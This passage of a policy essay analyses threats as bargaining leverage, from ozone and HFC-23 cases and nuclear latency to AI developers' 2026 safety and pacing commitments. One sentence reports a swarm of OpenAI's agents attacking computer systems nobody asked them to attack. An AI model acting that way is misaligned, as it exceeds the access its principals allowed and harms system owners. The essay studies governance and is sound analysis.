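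Barrett doubts that climate negotiators could simply copy the ban. Products made with fossil fuels are everywhere, and two identical ones may have caused very different emissions. Even under the Montreal Protocol, the parties dropped a plan to restrict goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, because experts found it unworkable. A broader and harsher penalty would do more harm to the countries imposing it, so they'd be less likely to carry it out. Countries might also see it as illegitimate and start a trade war, as several threatened to do over aviation.

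### Paying factories not to release a gas

Others have threatened to damage a shared resource unless someone paid. The most lucrative case involved HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. One tonne of HFC-23 warms the planet as much as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and factories can destroy it cheaply. Under the UN's Clean Development Mechanism, factories in developing countries earned carbon credits for destroying it and sold them to buyers in richer countries that needed to meet emission targets.

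Grist's *China committing climate blackmail* (2011) cites an EU estimate that the credits cost 70 times as much as destroying the gas. Barrett quotes an estimate from the lawyer Michael Wara that paying directly to destroy the gas would cost less than €100 million and save €4.6 billion, which implies a ratio of about 47 to one. Wara also found that producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant. This gave them a reason to make more refrigerant than their customers wanted, so that they would have more waste gas to destroy.

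When the EU moved to stop accepting the credits, Chinese officials warned that factories might release the gas. In November 2011, shortly before the UN climate talks in Durban, the Environmental Investigation Agency's *China Threatens Massive Venting of Super Greenhouse Gases* called this a demand for "a climate ransom". The campaign group wanted to end the credits, so it had reason to describe the warning in the harshest terms. As reported, the officials were predicting what companies would do without payment rather than promising to make them do it. But the government could have ordered the companies to destroy the gas, and it had a direct financial interest in the credits.

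The Environmental Investigation Agency's *China threat to vent super greenhouse gases in bid to extort billions* reports that the Chinese government had collected $1.3 billion through a 65% tax on the projects. The group estimated that this could pay to destroy all the HFC-23 China produced for decades, so money was not the obstacle. The prediction was still believable, because a factory saves a little by venting the gas and the damage falls on the whole world. China was already releasing at least as much as it destroyed, since about half of its refrigerant production did not qualify for credits.

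The warning failed to protect the payments. The EU went ahead with its ban, and within weeks of the warning the scheme's UN board cut the number of credits for each project by two thirds, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Massive climate subsidies for HFCs industry to continue*. Nature World News' *Nonprofit warns ticking climate bomb form HFC 23* (2013) describes the credits as virtually unmarketable by June 2013, when the campaigners expected most of the Chinese plants in the scheme to begin venting. Bose (2013) notes in *HFC-23 emissions on the rise* that factories in developed countries were also releasing the gas.

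The factories had nevertheless made large profits before the buyers lost patience. Campaigners put them at about $2.8 billion for the 19 plants in the scheme, SolveClimate News' *World Bank Caught in Controversy* reports. A UN spokesman denied that anyone had gamed the system, saying that a cap limited the credits each project could earn. A cap would limit overproduction, but it would not bring the price closer to the cost.

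Ending the payments did not solve the problem. China later subsidised HFC-23 destruction with its own funds, and in 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to require factories to destroy the gas as far as practicable. Yet atmospheric measurements showed that global emissions reached a record high in 2018, even though China and India had reported deep cuts. The buyers were right that they had been overpaying, but the officials may have been right that many factories would vent the gas without payment.

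### Ecuador's offer to leave its oil underground

Ecuador made a more open offer in 2007. Its Yasuní National Park is one of the most biodiverse places in the world, and the ITT oil fields beneath part of it hold about 846 million barrels. President Rafael Correa offered to leave this oil in the ground if other countries paid $3.6 billion, half of the $7.2 billion Ecuador expected to lose. The plan would have kept an estimated 400 million tons of carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere, at $9 a ton.

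Ecuador's threat to drill if nobody paid was easy to believe, because it owned the oil, needed the money and could hire companies to extract it. It didn't need military or market power. But Ecuador could not make anyone contribute, and the harm from drilling was spread across the world. A country that expected to suffer a twentieth of the climate damage would gain by paying the whole bill only if each ton of carbon dioxide did at least $180 of damage worldwide, and even then it would do better to let other countries pay.

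Ecuador received $13.3 million in six years, or 0.37% of what it had asked for, according to *Ecuador dumps Amazon nature for oil scheme* (2013). Donors had pledged $116 million, according to Americas Quarterly, but even if they had paid it all, the total would have been less than 4% of the target. The ten countries in Millard-Ball's geoengineering model can fail in the same way, because none wants to contribute when the group is certain to fall far short.

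Potential donors also had reason to worry that Ecuador would not keep its promise. Ecuador and the UN Development Programme set up a trust fund in August 2010 to manage the contributions, but the fund could not control the decisions of future Ecuadorian governments. The oil was also becoming more valuable. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Ecuador Yasuni ITT Initiative* gives a later estimate of more than $10 billion in lost revenue. By that estimate, even if Ecuador had received the full $3.6 billion in contributions, keeping its promise would have cost it at least $6.4 billion, up from the original $3.6 billion.

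Germany, the largest European donor, withdrew its support. The development researcher Imme Scholz examines that decision in Martin and Scholz's *Ecuador's Yasuní-ITT Initiative*. In *The Yasuní-ITT Initiative*, Ramón Sánchez (2025) argues that fear of setting a precedent contributed to the initiative's failure. He reads that fear as rich countries defending their position in the world economy. The simpler worry that every country with oil under a forest could ask for the same deal would have had the same effect.

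Correa ended the initiative on 15 August 2013, telling Ecuadorians that the world had failed them. "We weren't asking for charity," he said, as PBS (2013) reported. He argued that other countries shared responsibility for the climate and the forest. Production in the ITT fields began in 2016. In August 2023, about 59% of Ecuadorian voters chose in a referendum to stop it, giving up the income that foreign governments would not replace. The government began closing wells the following year.

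### Raising a standard or causing harm

Threats to impose a stricter standard have worked better than the other threats. The United States changed the design of the world's tankers twice, and the EU got at least a weak global scheme for aviation. The HFC-23 warning did not save the credits, and Ecuador raised almost nothing. But the threats about standards came from larger powers, so their success partly reflects that power. Europe's retreat supports this, since its threat weakened once China found a way to hurt Airbus.

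The two kinds of threat also look different to outsiders. A government that closes its ports to unsafe ships is exercising a familiar right, and its own shipowners must follow the same rule. Foreign governments may still object, especially if the rule applies outside that country's territory. Someone who asks for money to prevent damage is likely to be accused of "blackmail" or demanding a "ransom", even if the request is as reasonable as Ecuador's. Those accusations make paying politically harder, whatever the payment would achieve.

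Carrying out a threat to raise standards usually costs the threatener something. American consumers would have paid more for oil, and European workers stood to lose aircraft orders. Threats to cause harm can be more credible because carrying them out can make or save money. Ecuador would earn billions by drilling, and a refrigerant factory would save the cost of destroying its gas. Yet these threats can also win less. In these two cases, the harm was spread so widely that no single target had much reason to pay to prevent it.

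A stricter standard rewards companies that prepare for it, as the American chemical companies did by patenting substitutes before the Montreal Protocol. Payments for avoiding harm can reward the capacity to cause it. The HFC-23 credits made producing the gas profitable, whereas the Protocol's fund covered the cost of compliance, which gave factories much less reason to produce extra pollution. Paying a threatener is safer if the payment stays close to the cost of restraint.

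A threat to deploy AI alone is mostly a threat to cause harm. The United States threatened to keep unsafe tankers out of its ports, whereas a developer would be threatening to release a system that puts other people at risk. The developer might also profit from the release, as Ecuador did from drilling. If the target refused, bystanders would face the same risk even if the developer had been asking for higher safety standards.

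The developer would have some advantages over Ecuador. A rival company or government might fear the system enough to meet the demand alone instead of waiting for others to contribute. The target would also spend the money on its own safety work instead of paying the developer, so other developers would have less reason to copy the threat, though they might still hope to slow down a competitor. And like the extra refrigerant, a dangerous AI system can be built to bargain with, whereas Ecuador could not create more oil.

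A state with a large market could make a threat closer to the American one without deploying anything, by refusing to admit AI systems that fell below its safety standard. The state would need customers that foreign developers could not do without and industries that could withstand retaliation.

### The threats that left no record

These famous cases may make threats seem to work more often than they do, because writers looking for examples of effective pressure will naturally choose successes. Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft*, concludes that a few environmental treaties succeed, including the Montreal Protocol, but that most fail to change what states do.

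Barrett recounts two of Europe's earlier, less well-known attempts to influence climate policy. In 1992 the European Community offered to adopt a carbon tax if other rich countries did too. They refused, and it dropped the tax. Before the Kyoto Protocol, it offered to cut emissions by 15% on the same condition. They refused again, and it settled for 8%. Both were conditional offers with no penalty for refusal, so they don't show that threats fail, but they belong in the history alongside the tanker and ozone cases.

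Successful threats can also go unrecorded. If a shipping company quietly improves its tankers after a private warning from a port authority, nobody may write about it. A government may also comply before a threat becomes public and then present the decision as its own idea. To estimate a success rate, researchers would need a list of threats compiled before anyone knew the outcomes, and even that would miss private ones.

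## What does bargaining over nuclear programmes show?

Several governments have used the possibility of building nuclear weapons as leverage in negotiations. *Nuclear latency* is the technical ability to build a bomb, and one measure of it is how quickly a country could do so. A government with enough latency can offer not to build a bomb if others meet its demands, and hint that it may build one if they refuse. Like a developer that threatens to deploy AI alone, it must convince its target that it would go ahead if the target refused and hold back if the target conceded.

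The hardest part of building a nuclear bomb is making the *fissile material* for its core, which is either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment plants increase the proportion of the uranium isotope that can sustain an explosion, and reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both kinds of plant also have civilian uses, so a country can get close to being able to build a bomb while running an ordinary energy programme.

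The United States has been the target in most of these cases. A few bombs would help a weak enemy deter American forces, and an ally with its own bombs might drag the United States into a war. By 1975 enough allies had tried to exploit this worry that the CIA expected such cases to become more common.

### Why leverage peaks in the middle

The political scientist Tristan Volpe (2017) argues in *Atomic Leverage* that a country has the most leverage when it has only just become able to make fissile material, rather than when it is closest to a bomb.

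A country with too little nuclear capability is not believed when it threatens to build weapons. In the mid-1970s South Korea tried to win new American security commitments by starting a small weapons programme, but it could not make fissile material and depended on a French contract for a reprocessing plant. *Proliferation Persuasion* (Volpe 2015) recounts that American officials threatened to reconsider the whole alliance, and South Korea cancelled the contract.

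A country with much more nuclear capability has trouble making a believable promise to stop, because it has more to dismantle before anyone will trust it and more people at home who want the programme to continue. Volpe compares this to the way an industry becomes locked in to a technology. Engineers gain skills they can use only in the programme, each new plant makes the others more useful, and scientists, politicians and officers come to depend on its budget.

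Some invented figures show how these two problems produce a peak. In the earlier example, the target would lose 30 from deployment and 6 by complying, so complying made sense only if it lowered the risk of deployment by more than 20 percentage points. Suppose the same threshold applies to a bomb.

| State of the programme | Chance of a bomb if the target refuses | Chance if the target complies | Reduction |
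|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot make fissile material | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
| Almost ready to make it | 50% | 15% | 35 points |
| Has enough for a bomb | 90% | 75% | 15 points |

Only the country in the middle row can get what it demands. The most advanced country is the most dangerous, but meeting its demand achieves too little. It could still get a deal if surrendering material and admitting inspectors lowered the 75% to below 70%, but it would then be giving up much more than the country in the middle row.

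### Nineteen attempts

Volpe (2023), in *Leveraging Latency*, lists 19 attempts between 1956 and 2015 to use a nuclear programme as leverage over a great power. He includes a case only if the government linked an open or implied threat to a clear demand. He counts an attempt as a success if the great power did what the government asked, although he adds that a government can lose more than it gains from a success.

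| Result | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Success (6) | Japan 1964–70, West Germany 1966–69, Italy 1967–69, North Korea 1991–94, Libya 2003, Iran 2013–15 |
| Partial success (2) | West Germany 1963–66, Iran 2003–05 |
| Failure (11) | France 1956–57, Japan 1957–60, West Germany 1961–63, Australia 1968, South Korea 1974–75, South Africa 1977–78, Pakistan 1978–79, Romania 1985, North Korea 2002–08, Iran 2009–10, Saudi Arabia 2015 |

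Japan's threat was indirect. As the country built a civilian nuclear industry, its leaders hinted that they might keep the option of a bomb. Japan joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have given up nuclear weapons, only after the United States had agreed to stronger defence commitments and the return of Okinawa. West Germany asked for a share in the control of NATO's nuclear weapons and got a permanent seat on a committee that discusses nuclear planning, which Volpe counts as a partial success.

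The list supports his theory, but not conclusively. There are only six successes, and Volpe used the same history to set the limits of the middle range. The United States also had other reasons to keep allies such as Japan content. Some of the classifications are debatable. Volpe counts North Korea's attempt of 2002–08 as a failure, yet the country received energy aid in 2007 and an American promise to remove it from the list of state sponsors of terrorism. In his 2015 study, he treated Iran's later success as a deal from the advanced end of the range, where he expects deals to be hardest to reach.

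His measure also does not include how long a deal lasts. He counts North Korea's 1994 agreement as a success, although it collapsed eight years later.

### The deal with North Korea

By the early 1990s North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon that produced plutonium, a reprocessing plant, and two much larger reactors under construction. International inspectors had found signs that it had extracted more plutonium than it admitted. According to *Revisiting the Agreed Framework* (38 North, 2015), by the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis, the worst-case American estimate of the hidden stock was about 8.5 kilograms, enough for one or possibly two bombs, but the stock might have been only a few grams.

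In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, which requires three months' notice. It suspended the withdrawal one day before the notice period ended. It also prepared to extract plutonium from the fuel rods at Yongbyon, while offering to give up the programme in return for economic and political concessions. The talks stalled repeatedly. PBS's *20 years later commemorating war averted* credits a last-minute visit by former president Jimmy Carter with opening the way to an agreement.

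The two governments signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea promised to freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant within a month, let inspectors monitor the freeze, and remain in the NPT. In return, the United States promised to arrange two modern power reactors that would be less useful for making weapons, with a target date of 2003. Until the first reactor was finished, North Korea would receive 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year. The United States also promised to lower trade barriers and give a formal assurance that it would not attack North Korea with nuclear weapons.

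NTI's *US-DPRK Agreed Framework / Six-Party Talks* (2021) reproduces the text, which sets out the exchange in stages. North Korea had to account fully for its past plutonium after much of the reactor project was complete but before it received the key nuclear parts. It would finish dismantling its old reactors when the new ones were ready. Each side could therefore withhold something valuable if the other stopped cooperating.

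The freeze kept a large amount of plutonium out of North Korean weapons. Inspectors monitored about 8,000 used fuel rods containing 20 to 28 kilograms of plutonium. The CIA estimated that the two unfinished reactors would have produced about 275 kilograms a year, enough for more than 30 bombs even at 8.5 kilograms each. Thomas Hubbard, a former American ambassador to South Korea, said in 2003 that North Korea could have had as many as 100 weapons by then without the agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*.

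The United States was slow to deliver what it had promised. Congress controlled the money and used it to influence the agreement, so the oil arrived irregularly and the reactors fell behind schedule. Builders poured the first concrete only in August 2002, and the first reactor would not have been running before 2008. Trust also suffered in 1998, when North Korea tested a long-range missile and American officials suspected it of hiding a reactor underground. North Korea let American inspectors visit the site, and they found tunnels unsuitable for a reactor.

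North Korea was meanwhile buying equipment to enrich uranium, which would give it another route to a bomb. American officials confronted it in October 2002. The Bush administration could have tried to negotiate limits on uranium while keeping the plutonium freeze, but it suspended its side of the deal. John Bolton, a senior official who opposed the agreement, later called the intelligence "the hammer I had been looking for". The oil shipments stopped in November. North Korea expelled the inspectors on 31 December and announced in January that it was leaving the NPT. It restarted the reactor, extracted the plutonium from the stored rods, and tested a nuclear device in 2006.

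Lewis thinks the United States should have kept the agreement, because North Korea had largely honoured its promise about plutonium and obtained much more plutonium once the freeze ended. Lewis seems right about the consequences, but North Korea's uranium programme shows that a government can honour the main restriction in a deal while working on something the inspectors are not watching. North Korea, meanwhile, never received the new reactors it was promised in return for freezing its existing ones. A threatener whose reward takes ten years to arrive has to rely on politicians who were not in office when the target agreed to provide it.

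### Iran after its success

Iran bargained from a more advanced position. Between 2010 and 2013 it built up a large stockpile of low-enriched uranium, which American officials saw as an attempt to push them into a deal. Its 2015 agreement with six world powers required it to undo much of this work. Volpe (2024) reports in *Playing With Proliferation* that Iran shut down almost two thirds of its operating centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), gave up most of the stockpile, filled a reactor core with concrete and accepted unusually intrusive inspections. Many Iranian officials and commanders objected, and the supreme leader had to step in to keep the negotiations going.

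These concessions made Iran's promise believable, but they did not guarantee that the United States would keep its own. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018. Iran slowly resumed some of its nuclear work, apparently to bring the Americans back, but this failed. By 2024 Volpe thought Iran had lost interest in trading its programme for concessions and was hoping that being close to a bomb would deter its enemies.

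Iran's ability to build a bomb later did not deter Israel and the United States, which bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again in early 2026. Iran had no nuclear weapon to retaliate with, and its progress gave its enemies a reason to strike first. Verma (2026), in *Emerging Nuclear Dynamics in West Asia and Northeast Asia*, argues that the attacks on the nuclear sites have strengthened other governments' belief that only a nuclear capability can protect a regime. If so, the next country that is able to build a bomb but doesn't yet have one may try to finish it in secret instead of stopping to negotiate.

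South Korea is a recent, milder case. In January 2023 its president suggested that the country might need its own nuclear weapons. Three months later the United States agreed to regular consultations on nuclear matters, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons. Some South Koreans considered the consultations a lesser substitute for having their own weapons. South Korea has an advanced nuclear industry, but agreements with the United States keep it from enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel on a large scale.

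### Do nuclear weapons help with demands at all?

Volpe's argument belongs to a wider dispute over whether countries that already have the bomb gain leverage from it. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to force another country to do something. Countries with nuclear weapons got their way about 20% of the time, compared with 32% for countries without them. Nuclear powers may make harder demands, so the gap does not mean that the weapons weaken threats. But Sechser and Fuhrmann found no sign of an advantage after allowing for other differences. They argue that nuclear weapons are a poor means of seizing territory, and that the consequences of using them would be too severe for a threat to be believable over anything less than survival.

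Matthew Kroenig reached a more favourable conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, published the same year. He found that, in crises where both sides had nuclear weapons, the side with the larger arsenal achieved its basic goals 54% of the time, and the side with the smaller arsenal 15%. Kroenig sees such a crisis as a contest in taking risks, like Schelling's passengers rocking the boat. In his account, the country that would suffer less in a nuclear war can let the danger grow for longer.

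Both findings could be true. Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether having the bomb helped a country's demands for change succeed. Kroenig compared larger arsenals with smaller ones, and in his data a country could win a crisis merely by defending what it already had. His sample also has only 26 pairs of opponents, some from the same crisis.

Neither study measures latency. A threat to acquire a weapon also differs from a threat to use one. A government may want the bomb for its own protection, so the target can easily believe that it would build one, but no such benefit makes a nuclear attack believable. Mehta and Whitlark note, however, that some researchers think only a usable weapon can deter an attack, and that others expect the pursuit of latency to invite sanctions and preventive strikes. A threat to release a dangerous AI system partly resembles both kinds of nuclear threat. The developer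 may want the benefits of deployment, as a government wants the bomb, but the release itself could cause the catastrophe, as a nuclear attack would.

### Where an AI developer's leverage might peak

Volpe expects the conflict between threats and assurances to arise with other technologies that a country could turn into military power. For AI, the nearest equivalent of an enrichment plant is a large cluster of chips, and trained weights resemble fissile material. On that comparison, a developer would have the most leverage when everyone could see that it was able to train a dangerous system but had not yet done so. It could then offer to stop the training run, as North Korea stopped its reactors.

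The developer could protect itself from sabotage by waiting until it had finished training and hidden the weights, but its promise to hold back would then be worth much less. The nuclear comparison fails in three ways, each of which affects the threat and the assurance differently.

**AI is harder to observe than uranium enrichment.** Enrichment happens in stages, and inspectors can count centrifuges, measure how far a country has enriched its uranium and seal the containers. Outsiders can't measure a hidden model's capabilities in this way. A developer can therefore bluff more easily, which gives its target more reason to doubt the threat. The developer can answer these doubts by letting the target test the system, much as a country might show inspectors its enriched uranium.

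The assurance is much harder to repair. A developer can hand over a copy of its weights and keep another, whereas North Korea could not use the plutonium in a sealed container without breaking the seal. In the invented figures for a country in the middle range, complying lowered the chance of a bomb from 50% to 15%. If poor verification meant that complying lowered the chance of deployment only from 50% to 35%, the target should refuse. North Korea's experience suggests that even good verification of one model might not be enough if the developer trained another elsewhere.

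**AI earns money long before the final step.** A bomb brings in no revenue, and a government that builds one risks sanctions and war. An AI developer can expect customers to pay for a better system, which makes its threat to deploy more believable. That expected income also makes a promise to wait more expensive to keep, and investors and employees will press the developer to release the system, as scientists and officers press a government to continue a nuclear programme. If these pressures raise the chance of deployment to 70% after a refusal and 40% after compliance, the threat is more frightening than before, but complying lowers the risk by only 30 percentage points instead of the earlier 35.

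Civilian nuclear power was valuable too, but Japan could keep its power stations while promising not to build a bomb. An AI developer could make a similar promise if there were a clear line between the systems it would sell and those it would withhold. Otherwise it would have to give up part of its business. The Agreed Framework offered North Korea oil to replace the energy it lost by freezing its reactors. A target that spends more on its own AI safety does not compensate the threatener for the business it gives up.

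**AI may pass through the middle range quickly.** Japan needed eight years to open its first centrifuge plant with foreign help, and Iran needed 17 under tighter export controls. That leaves time for diplomacy. The crisis that produced the Agreed Framework lasted 18 months. If an AI developer took only six months to go from almost being able to build a dangerous system to having one ready, negotiations as long as that crisis would finish a year too late. The target would feel more pressure to decide, but it might not believe the threat until the developer had left the middle range and the best time for a deal had passed.

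Rapid progress would also make a promise to withhold one particular AI system lose its value sooner. The 1994 freeze was more useful than a promise not to assemble a bomb because it stopped North Korea from producing more plutonium at the sites it covered. To make a similar commitment, an AI developer would have to stop training stronger systems, which would be a bigger sacrifice than delaying a release and could let its rivals catch up.

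## Are companies and governments using this leverage now?

No company or government is publicly known to have threatened to deploy a powerful AI system alone unless others invest more in safety, but private threats may have left no record. The closest public statements are policies on how to respond to a careless rival and arguments for racing.

Under such a policy, a developer may relax its own safeguards if a rival releases something dangerous. The rival can prevent this by holding back the release, without spending more on safety than it does now. Arguments for racing don't set even that condition. According to Lawfare, Vice President JD Vance has warned that America could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if it pauses to focus on safety. Chinese officials may find this menacing, but Vance named nothing that China could do to make the United States wait.

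### Permission to follow a careless rival

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and decides which safeguards they need. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI published on 15 April 2025, says "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the four conditions for doing so. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

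Two other leading developers make some precautions depend on the rest of the industry. Anthropic's 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework treats some protections as recommendations to the whole field, because they achieve little if only one company adopts them.

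OpenAI's clause comes closest to a threat among these policies, since it specifies the conduct that would trigger it. But in Schelling's terms it is a warning rather than a threat, because a company losing customers to a careless rival would want to relax its safeguards anyway.

The possibility that OpenAI would relax its own safeguards in response might discourage a rival from releasing a system without them. Suppose the rival would gain 10 from the release, mostly by taking OpenAI's customers, and lose 6 through lawsuits and lost trust. It would release the system if OpenAI did nothing. If OpenAI immediately relaxed its safeguards and won most of the customers back, the rival would gain only 4, less than it would lose, and would do better to wait. But OpenAI has promised to investigate first. If it responded halfway through the period in which the rival could profit, the rival would gain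 7, which is still enough to make the release worthwhile.

The rival would also have little to fear except lost sales. The countries in Millard-Ball's model cut their emissions because someone else's geoengineering would hurt them. OpenAI promises that its adjustment will not make the world much more dangerous, which makes the clause responsible but weakens it as leverage.

The clause could lower safety standards across the industry. Suppose two careful companies have safeguards that rate 8 out of 10, and a third releases a system with safeguards that rate 3. If the careful companies both drop to 4, they are still more protective than the third, but the average falls from 6.3 to 3.7. The least careful developer has then pulled the others close to its own level. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether its own adjustment meets that condition, and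 each company's step may look harmless on its own.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. A less careful rival would not have to pay this, which gives OpenAI an incentive to relax its safeguards. The 2025 clause may not last, because OpenAI was revising the framework after one of its models, Astra, came close to a critical threshold for hacking ability.

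OpenAI's clause seems more likely to excuse lower standards than to raise them, because it offers rivals nothing for doing more than they do now. A developer that wanted its rivals to do more could promise to match them, for instance by spending a fifth of its computing power on safety if they did the same.

### The race to the top

Anthropic says it influences its competitors by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this a "race to the top", in which a company shows that a careful practice is workable and competition for staff and customers then spreads it. When someone joins Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few people have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

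In the two-move game, unless A can deploy alone, B gets 2 more by refusing to invest than by investing. A's threat makes refusing worse for B, whereas the race to the top makes investing better. If a reputation for safety brought B staff and customers worth more than 2, B would invest without being threatened or having to trust a promise that A would hold back afterwards.

A recent example concerns *embedded evaluators*, outside specialists who work inside a company with access much like an employee's and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. In September 2026, Anthropic said it would admit them whatever its competitors did. Altman soon said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei says a White House accord has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry. But OpenAI had just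 had a serious security incident, which may have influenced it more than Anthropic's example did.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the commitment but thinks neither company has given evaluators all the access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. He also suspects that some applicants praise a company's safety practices just to seem like a good fit, which would lead its competitors to overestimate how much recruits care about those practices. Market pressure works best on practices that outsiders can see. A job applicant can easily find out whether a company has embedded evaluators, but not how much of its computing power goes to safety research.

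Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic draws its competitors into a faster race to superintelligence while it tries to raise their standards. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field, but says it also gives a company more influence. He adds that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, leading is justified only if the extra influence is worth the extra speed, and Amodei doesn't estimate either.

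### What companies will do alone

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,386 signatories, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want America to Outsource Its Sovereignty* reports that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Dossier opposes the idea as "unilateral technological disarmament", arguing that nobody could check whether China was complying. But the signatories asked for an international effort and did not offer to slow down on their own.

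Amodei went further in September. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company admits embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
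3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic would do only the first regardless of what others did. Amodei also put a limit on the second. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's view that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them.

Other leaders supported him, but they did not all mean the same thing. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce the risk from public deployment, but not the risk of a developer losing control of a system it was testing or using internally. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Yet Google released four Gemini 4 models between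 mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has also paused new frontier releases until it is better at detecting misuse. When Anthropic trains a model more capable than its predecessors, it now waits 14 days before using the model for research on future ones, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days.

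The difference between 14 days and 60 suggests how much of Anthropic's restraint depends on its rivals. Amodei considers even a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He tied the start of training to Anthropic's own progress, so competitors lose nothing by ignoring him. He could have tried to use the delay as leverage by saying that Anthropic would start training in January unless its competitors adopted the same security measures.

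The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), companies would agree on each limit and exceed it only after showing they had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but argued that companies could easily game this measure. If he is right, a company could build a much more capable system without appearing to pass the limit.

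| | Already doing or promised alone | Depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| July signatories | Nothing | An international effort to slow development |
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators, a training delay of at least six weeks, a 14-day wait before new models help build others | Shared limits on the pace of progress, a wait of 60 to 90 days, an agreement with China |
| OpenAI | Embedded evaluators, closer monitoring of its models | Shared limits on how far AI exceeds human ability |

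A competitor might reasonably wonder whether a leading company that calls for shared limits just wants to protect its lead. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, told Freedom Bunker's readers that Amodei's plan would let established companies write the rules and shut everyone else out. Anthropic's delay is some evidence against this, because a company that only wanted to slow its rivals would have no reason to slow down first. But Anthropic would also gain from better security, so the delay isn't conclusive.

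### Washington and Beijing reject the slowdown

President Trump attacked Amodei's September proposal and, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, called it a conspiracy. Other American officials were more measured. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies to be accountable for what they built but also thought the country had to stay ahead. Defence Secretary Hegseth had already argued that moving too slowly on military AI was riskier than deploying imperfectly aligned systems.

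Hegseth's statement comes closest to a government saying that it will deploy despite the danger, but he was explaining a policy to his own department and did not ask China to do anything. Similarly, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who argued that a lead of six to nine months meant that "every month counts". His argument would still apply if China doubled its spending on safety, so China could not make him more willing to wait by spending more.

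China's state media also dismissed the slowdown. *China Daily* called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. In Global Times' *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, published on 16 September, Chinese experts said that the companies calling for a slowdown and the officials rejecting it both wanted to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would actually slow down, saying they all wanted others to do so while they kept running.

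These newspapers reflect the Chinese government's public line, but an expert's comment in one of them is not a negotiating position. Ma also spoke more than two months before Anthropic announced its training delay. His suspicion was still understandable, because Amodei used the same essay to call for restraint, tighter controls on chip sales to China, and a crackdown on *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

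Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks the Chinese government takes AI risk seriously and is planning a good deal of regulation, but won't accept the premise that China's own progress is the problem. If she is right, American demands for safety measures might work better than demands that China stay behind.

The US and Chinese governments have continued to talk. Their plan for a hotline to report AI incidents followed Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, and Amodei welcomed it. Trivium China expected a new dialogue on AI safety to begin in November. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) had recommended using such talks to identify urgent safety problems and share research, neither of which requires either country to slow down first.

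### Trading throttling for pacing

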